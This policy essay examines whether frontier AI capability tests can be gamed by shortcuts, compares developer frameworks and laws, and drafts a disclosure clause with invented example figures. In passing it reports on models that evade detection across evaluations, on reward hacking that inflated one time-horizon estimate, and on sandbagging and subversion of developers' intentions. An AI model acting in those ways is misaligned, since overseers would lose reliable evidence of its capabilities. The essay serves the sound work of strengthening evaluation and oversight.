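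In its governance framework, OpenAI says that certain evaluations can help rule a capability out, but that "passing them does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". This is the right way to treat a test that models can pass by using shortcuts. OpenAI also promises appropriate safety margins, and says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

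The same passage repeats the Preparedness Framework's phrase about methodological robustness and its treatment of elicitation as a lower bound. It omits the promises to use the highest-capability settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses, so the document OpenAI wrote to satisfy the law is less specific on these points than its own framework.

OpenAI also says it will document why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. A fault in a gating test could easily be such a condition. If OpenAI relied on a low score and later found that the grader had rejected correct answers, it would need to revisit the justification. The commitment is general enough to cover this case, but OpenAI could also write a justification without mentioning the quality of its tests.

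One of the loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's framework describes a model that can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. A developer would have difficulty ruling this out with ordinary scores, because a model with this capability could defeat the tests that produce them. OpenAI says its loss-of-control tiers are still exploratory, except those on self-improvement.

Anthropic says in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that its other compliance frameworks address the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53. Dropping the validity clause from the policy therefore didn't necessarily change the company's legal duties.

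ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and criticised a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Those complaints are about OpenAI's conduct and its control of its models, so they give little indication of whether the state would act over an invalid capability test.

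New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and annual audits under Illinois' SB 315 begin in 2028. Neither requirement applied when Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their cards for Mythos 5.1 and Astra. How useful an audit is for detecting shortcuts will depend on whether the auditor can question the tests. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework would face the same problem as a regulator enforcing SB 53.

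### The European Union's standard for tests

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable models. Companies can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply, but the duties apply whether or not they sign.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to conduct rigorous evaluations with internal validity (the result is sound within the test's own set-up), external validity (the result is a good guide to what the model would do elsewhere) and reproducibility. The chapter covers elicitation separately.

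These terms describe the faults in earlier tests. If a model scores 55% on a biology test without seeing the questions, the test has a problem with internal validity, because the model's score with the questions included may not reflect knowledge of biology. If the model knows the answers but couldn't use them in a laboratory, the problem is external validity. Another team that reran the test and got the same 55% would have reproduced the result without solving either problem.

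The chapter does not name ablation baselines, so the Code gives a regulator no automatic right to see them. The regulator would still have good grounds to ask about shortcuts and why a signatory believes a multiple-choice test is valid. A choices-only score would be an obvious answer, but the signatory might offer other evidence, such as results from open-ended questions.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information from developers and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

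The public may still see very little of what developers report under the Code. Signatories send detailed reports on their models to the EU's AI Office, while the Code asks them to publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its own safety framework under the Code. A developer could therefore give the AI Office a complete set of ablation baselines and leave them out of its system card. This is another reason not to assume that baselines missing from the system card of a model covered by the Code were never run.

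### Assessors under the White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, but it has already given some outsiders better access. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI has since signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or evaluate AI systems.

Depending on the project, the assessors can see model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, and can talk to the people who did the work. An assessor with that access could search the training data for test questions and find out whether OpenAI ran a check that its system card doesn't mention.

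The first projects focus on alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and on safeguards. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Its project is the closest to a validity audit, but it doesn't cover the biology, cyber or self-improvement scores OpenAI uses to judge its models' capabilities.

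Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the details of Apollo's project, which will assess claims including that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not lead models to subvert their developers' intentions. This claim has the same structure as a rule-out claim, so it needs a positive control. Apollo could run the evaluations on a model trained to be subversive and check whether they detect the subversion.

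The publication terms are fairly good. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, even if it is evidence for a conclusion. It can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo also faces a restriction on publishing what it learns from OpenAI's staff. If an employee mentioned that nobody ran an ablation baseline on a gating test, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. This would still tell readers more than a system card that doesn't mention the check.

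Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors, but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. The difference matters because assessors whose access depends on the agreed project can't always follow a problem into another part of the company.

The table compares the texts. "Voluntary" means that a company does not have to adopt the text, but a voluntary promise may still have legal consequences.

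| Text | Binding or voluntary | Language on validity | Public disclosure | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Voluntary | No explicit duty; staff look for methodological weaknesses | Risk Reports, with redactions | None specified for an invalid test |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Voluntary | "High precision and high recall"; methodological robustness is a factor in decisions | System cards describe the tests | The Safety Advisory Group may order more research |
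| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Written to meet legal duties | "Science-backed" evaluations; methodological robustness is a factor in decisions | OpenAI publishes the framework | Depends on the law concerned |
| California's SB 53 | Binding on large frontier developers | Depends largely on the developer's own framework | The framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
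| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary to sign; the AI Act is binding | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | Summaries where needed; fuller reports go to the AI Office | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Voluntary | OpenAI describes assessments of safety controls, not of capability tests | Assessors' reports, with possible redactions | No legal penalty |

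## What could a minimal validity requirement say?

Several groups have drafted rules for good evaluation, and at least one directly addresses shortcuts. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public tool that collects reported test results and shows what information is missing. They also condensed 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice into a reporting checklist. One item covers how far factors other than the tested skill, such as "format effects, shortcuts, confounders", might influence scores.

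An ablation baseline would be a good answer to that question, but so would a sentence of opinion, because the item doesn't require a number. It also doesn't specify what should happen if the answer is "a great deal". Reuel and colleagues deliberately chose a permissive standard. Evaluators can leave fields blank, and the checklist has no grades or pass marks. It is still a draft, which the researchers are using to find out where experts agree.

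RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) is more closely tied to the law, because its intended readers include companies that must evaluate general-purpose AI (GPAI) models under the EU AI Act. RAND, a research nonprofit, collected practices that may promote internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, the three properties named in the EU's Code of Practice. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the reporting measures include registering the analysis in advance, specifying prompting techniques and compute budgets, and giving baseline scores for comparison.

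Reuel and colleagues compared seven evaluation frameworks on 11 topics and judged that RAND's suggestions clearly address nine. The suggestions only partly cover the other two, which are the later stages of an evaluation's life cycle and its goals and context. The gap in "goals and context" matters for release decisions because that part of Reuel and colleagues' own checklist covers which results would trigger which actions. RAND also offers only suggestions, so it doesn't specify which of them a company must follow before relying on a score.

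Even the term "validity" is open to interpretation. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), an earlier proposal, places the control of spurious correlations under internal validity but construct validity under external validity. A company and a regulator could agree that tests must be valid but disagree about which kind of validity a shortcut undermines. A rule that names the required check, such as an ablation baseline, avoids this dispute.

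OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) comes closer to such a rule. OpenAI wants evaluators to pair headline scores with a discussion of five hazards: reward hacking, refusals, contamination, broken problems and sandbagging. It also wants evaluation standards to cover how assessors looked for these hazards and how confirmed cases affected the score. If it is fair to ask this of METR or SecureBio, OpenAI can fairly be asked to do the same for its own gating tests. But a discussion need not contain numbers, and the nearest OpenAI comes to an ablation baseline is suggesting a test of whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

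### A draft clause

The clause below is an illustration. No developer or regulator has proposed it.

1. This requirement applies to gating tests, meaning any test whose result the developer cites as a reason for judging that a model has or has not reached a capability threshold.
2. For each test format, the developer names in advance one ablation baseline and one positive control. It runs both for every gating test in that format, and gives the ablated run the same tools, budget and care in prompting as the main run.
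3. The people who decide on release receive the results before they decide.
4. The system card shows the ablated score beside the headline score, with a 95% interval for each. It also states how many items the model passed in both runs, in only one, and in neither.
5. The developer may omit a check if the system card names the check and gives the reason.
6. If a check fails, the developer may not cite the score for a claim that depends on that check. A check omitted for lack of time or money counts as failed. A failed ablation baseline is not in itself a reason to weaken safeguards.

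**Scope and cost.** Part 1 keeps the cost down by covering only the scores a developer cites as evidence for a safety decision, since system cards include many benchmarks that have no bearing on one. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, likewise recommends a tiered strategy that applies the more rigorous and costly safety evaluations selectively. A developer couldn't avoid the requirement by declaring that a test isn't a gating test. It would have to stop using the score as evidence.

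Repeating a multiple-choice test adds very little work, but repeating an agent test adds more. Rerunning 40 tasks with an eight-hour limit each could take 320 hours of agent time, although a tester who runs them all in parallel would finish within a working day.

Positive controls require human participants, but a developer can often reuse the same controls. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) paid qualified biologists $200 per completed task. At that rate, the 34 scored attempts would have cost $6,800, which is very little for a company releasing a frontier model.

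Paying experts doesn't guarantee a good control, though. The biologists' mean scores on the three tasks were only 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20. On the third task, writing code for a laboratory robot, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly in all ten runs. Their success is the better control because it shows that a model can solve every version of the task using the test's own software. Anyone who tests a later model on the same set-up can reuse that control at no extra cost.

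Without part 3, a developer could run the checks after release, when the results could no longer affect the decision. McCaslin and colleagues' standard includes a related question about how long the developer allowed for interpreting results before deployment.

Developers who object that they have no days to spare can write the ablated prompts, build the reference solutions and rehearse the whole procedure on the previous model, so that only the ablated run has to wait for the new one. A company with no time for that run can still release the model under this clause, but it has to support its decision with other evidence.

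A developer that chose its ablation after seeing the main score could get almost any result it wanted. It could make a test look sound by removing too much, such as the question and most of the options, or by using a prompt that makes the model refuse. It could also make a high score look inflated, and so argue for looser restrictions, by removing too little, such as one unimportant sentence. Part 2 makes both harder by fixing the ablation for a whole format in advance.

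A poor prompt could still produce a misleadingly low ablated score. Testers can guard against this by comparing the ablated score with the score from a crude rule, such as always choosing the longest answer. That rule scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so a choices-only score of 30% would suggest that the tester hadn't prompted the model properly.

The main run and the ablated run need equal token budgets. OpenAI cites a UK AISI cyber evaluation in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. If a developer gave the main run the larger budget and the ablated run the smaller one, much of the gap between the scores could come from the budget.

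**Omitted checks.** Part 5 extends STREAM's report-or-explain rule by requiring a reason for each omission. Readers can also see whether the developer skipped a check or ran it and left it out of the card. Some reasons are good. For example, if an agent breaks into current, fully protected software through an unknown flaw, a positive control would add nothing. Part 6 counts lack of time as a failure because developers would otherwise soon learn to cite it whenever they expected a bad result.

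An ablation baseline fails if the ablated score is clearly above the score expected from guessing or doing nothing. A positive control fails if the reference solution, person or system doesn't reach the threshold score.

Shortcuts usually raise scores, so a developer whose ablation baseline fails may still cite a low score in a rule-out claim. But it must not present the score as a measure of what the model knows, or as proof that a new model is no better than the last. If the positive control fails, the low score can't support a rule-out claim.

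Many multiple-choice tests would fail the ablation baseline, because current models often score above chance when shown only the answer options. That is tolerable because the consequence is mild, and a developer that wants to make the wider claims can switch to open-ended questions.

### Which checks suit which tests?

No single check suits every format. The international network of AI institutes (NAAIMES, 2026) refers readers who need more on testing agents to four other documents, including METR's example protocol and NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards institute. The clause therefore leaves the choice to a table like this one, which a developer could update without rewriting its policy.

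| Format | Ablation baseline | Positive control | What both can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Hide the question and keep the options | Specialists answer the same items | Whether the model could answer without options |
| Image-based question | Replace the image with a blank and keep the text | Specialists answer with the image | A label inside the image that gives the answer away |
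| Open-ended answer graded by a model | Give the topic but withhold the details the answer depends on | The grader marks specialists' answers in varied wording | A grader that favours one model's style |
| Capture-the-flag | Give the task description but not the target system | A reference attack retrieves the flag in the same environment | An unintended route into the target |
| Long agent task | Withhold the data or files the work depends on | A reference solution passes within the same limits | An agent that does part of the work and cheats on the rest |

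The ablation baseline for model-graded answers is the least familiar. Suppose a question lists the ingredients, temperatures and timings of a loaf that failed to rise, and asks what went wrong. The ablated version says only that the loaf failed to rise. The model answers that the yeast may have been dead, or the dough too cold or too salty. If the grader passes this answer because one of the three guesses matches the answer key, a list of guesses can earn credit on the test, and the score on the full questions may be inflated in the same way.

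Testers should also compare the grader's scores with those of human graders. Caban gives no figure for the actual validity of two agent benchmarks because that would require a study comparing each benchmark's grader with human graders. Caban also warns that using models from one provider to write tasks, simulate users and grade answers can introduce shared biases, which make a test look more valid than it is. Using a grader from a different company is a simple precaution.

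For long agent tasks, the two checks in the clause are not enough. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, according to OpenAI. METR lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking. Neither withholding the input data nor running a reference solution would have revealed the reward hacking. A stricter clause would also require someone to read a sample of transcripts and report how many passes they rejected.

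Running a reference solution can also fail to reveal a fault that lowers scores. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write code for a real laboratory robot, and the robot assembled DNA in all three trials. The model had done worse in the simulated version of the task. The researchers suspect that it didn't always check its work in the simulation, whereas in the laboratory a human assistant passed error messages back until the code ran. A correct reference script would have passed the simulation, so the check would have found nothing wrong, even though the simulated score understated what the model could do with a little help.

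### A completed disclosure

The disclosure below follows the draft clause. All its figures are invented.

| Entry | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Test | Laboratory troubleshooting, 200 questions with four options each |
| Claim | The model is below the threshold, which the developer set in advance at 75% |
| Headline score | 132 of 200, or 66% (95% interval 59–73%) |
| Ablated score, questions hidden | 82 of 200, or 41% (95% interval 34–48%); guessing would give 25% |
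| Item-by-item results | 74 right in both runs, 58 only with the question, 8 only without it, 60 in neither |
| Refusals | None with the question, 6 without it |
| Positive control | Specialists averaged 84% on the same questions |
| Outcome | Ablation baseline failed; positive control passed |
| Permitted use of the score | Supports the claim that the model is below 75%; does not show how much the model knows or that it is no better than its predecessor |

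The whole disclosure fits on half a page and contains no question from the test.

In the item-by-item results, the model failed 118 questions when it saw only the options, and got 58 of those (49%) right when it could also read the questions. That figure is a better measure of what the questions contribute than the 66%. The eight items that the model got right only without the question are also worth checking, because they may be lucky guesses or the wording of the question may be misleading.

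Comparing item by item also makes the estimate more precise. Let *b* be the number of items the model passed only in the full run, *c* the number it passed only in the ablated run, and *n* the number of items. The gap between the scores is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

With *b* = 58, *c* = 8 and *n* = 200, the gap is 25 points, give or take 7. Treating the runs as two unrelated samples would have widened the margin to more than 9 points. Pairing removes some of the noise because an item's difficulty tends to be similar in both runs. Reuel and colleagues mention paired comparisons in their checklist as one way to estimate uncertainty, but a reader can make one only if the developer publishes the overlap.

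### How small is too small?

Many gating tests are much smaller than this. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Anthropic's private bioweapons test in its Opus 4 report has 33 questions, so a score of 50% would have a margin of about 17 points, or an interval from 33% to 67%.

If the threshold is 60%, that score can't support a rule-out claim on its own, because the upper end of its interval is above the threshold. For a 50% score, the developer would need 97 questions to bring the upper end below 60%.

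Ablation baselines are also imprecise when the question set is small. Suppose a model answers 17 of 33 questions correctly in the full run and 12 in the ablated run, which hides the questions. Eight are correct only in the full run and three only in the ablated run. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of 19 points. The developer can't tell whether hiding the questions made a difference, so the card should call the result inconclusive.

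A score of zero is also uncertain, although the usual formula gives it a margin of error of zero. If a model fails all 33 tasks on a test, the highest success rate *q* still reasonably compatible with that result is the solution to (1 − *q*)³³ = 0.05, or about 9%. The model might therefore still succeed on one similar task in eleven, which could be a serious risk if an attacker can try many times.

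Each ABC-Bench task has at most ten variations, and Liu and colleagues ran each model on each task ten times. Even a hundred runs on those variations would give little evidence of how the model would do on a new one. Liu and colleagues also mark scores as low-confidence when a model refused at least half of the samples, and developers could do the same in their own disclosures.

Adding questions is hard when only a few specialists can write them. A developer with a small test can still publish the score with an interval wide enough to reflect the small number of questions, and rely on other tests for the rule-out claim.

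### What can stay secret?

Disclosure is most difficult for biological tests, but a choices-only score reveals none of a test's content. The counts in the overlap don't reveal any either, as long as the developer doesn't link them to particular questions.

Developers have already accepted publishing similar numbers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into what developers can publish, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. The public tier generally includes a model's accuracy on a benchmark and a study's limitations, and an ablated score is both. The Forum adds that some results may be too sensitive to publish, but if a developer has already published the headline score, it would be hard to argue that the ablated one is more dangerous.

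The Forum also reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability. They argue that outsiders need to be able to review the claim, and that a model without the capability gives attackers less to exploit. This is a good reason to apply the clause in full to such claims.

Positive controls are more sensitive to disclose. A reference solution to a weapons-related task may be what an attacker wants, and a detailed account of how specialists solved it could be nearly as harmful. The Forum places in-depth evaluation methods in the trusted-experts tier and private datasets in the private tier.

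For this material, the developer can instead publish a statement from an outside body. McCaslin and colleagues recommend allowing this wherever a developer reasonably believes that publishing the material would be against the public interest.

The statement should be specific. Readers would learn almost nothing from "We have reviewed the developer's evaluations." An institute could instead confirm that it read all 33 questions, saw the reference answers pass the grader, and found the same 12 correct answers in the ablated run that the developer reported. It should also list anything it asked to see and didn't get. The developer would still have to publish the scores, because they are safe to publish and an institute's approval doesn't replace them.

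Elicitation details are a harder case, because a prompt that draws out dangerous knowledge in a test could do the same for an attacker. The Forum's experts couldn't agree on whether to publish such details, but the Forum suggests that a developer could publish the hours it spent on elicitation. Reporting hours would also help expose weak ablations. If a team spent 60 hours on the main prompt and 20 minutes on the choices-only prompt, readers would know that a low ablated score might reflect the lack of effort on that prompt.

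### How strict should the requirement be?

A safety framework or regulator could adopt these checks at three strengths.

| | Disclosure only | Disclosure with a consequence | Independent rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | Publish each result or explain its absence | Also give up claims that the results can't support | Give an outside evaluator the test and access to the model |
| Who judges the result | Readers | The developer first, then readers | The outside evaluator |
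| Main weakness | A bad result need not change anything | The developer marks its own work | It takes time, access and a qualified evaluator |

Disclosure alone is the easiest requirement to adopt, but a developer could write "we considered the risk of shortcuts" on every card and learn nothing. Requiring a number makes this harder because a team has to run a test to get one, though the team could still report the number and ignore it.

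Developers also might not fill in the boxes. Reuel and colleagues note that checklists are burdensome and that earlier documentation of this kind has not been widely adopted. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring metric they examined in public records, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to rerun the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the records included results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. On average, the outside results included 16.6% of the basic details, and the developers' results included 0.0%.

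Most of these are ordinary benchmarks, and developers may take more care with gating tests. A blank entry also doesn't show that the developer failed to record the information. But the missing details include some as simple as the maximum length of a model's answer, which is easy to disclose.

Adding a consequence gives the developer's staff a reason to look at the result. If a failed positive control means the developer can't cite its best biology test, someone will probably fix the test. Where the law holds a developer to its published framework, a regulator could enforce even a clause this short. But the developer decides what counts as a failure, and it will be tempted to be lenient. Setting the ablation and the pass mark in advance reduces this temptation but doesn't remove it.

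An independent rerun deals with it directly. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that third-party auditors should take over measurement from AI companies, as it says they have in every other high-stakes industry. That oversimplifies the history. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions data and testing for its diesel cars, and to Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases support checking a company's numbers, but because both industries were heavily regulated, they also show that outside scrutiny can fail for years.

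Reruns of AI tests are rare. In Reuel and colleagues' data, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of those differences probably come from chance or different settings, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling error. An evaluator who reruns an ablation baseline should therefore start with the developer's exact prompts, tools and budget before trying to improve on them. Otherwise, it will be unclear whether a different score comes from a mistake or a different set-up.

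Disclosure with a consequence is the best general rule. It takes little more work than disclosure alone, and it doesn't depend on evaluators who may not be available. Independent reruns are worth the extra work for rule-out claims at the highest thresholds, where a false all-clear would do the most harm.

The evaluator needn't rerun every check. Suppose a developer cites eight gating tests and misreports the check on one. If the evaluator picks three of the eight at random after the developer has committed to its results, there is a 37.5% chance of picking that one. That is a substantial risk for a company whose release depends on the score. The developer must not know the selection in advance, or it could take more care with those three tests.
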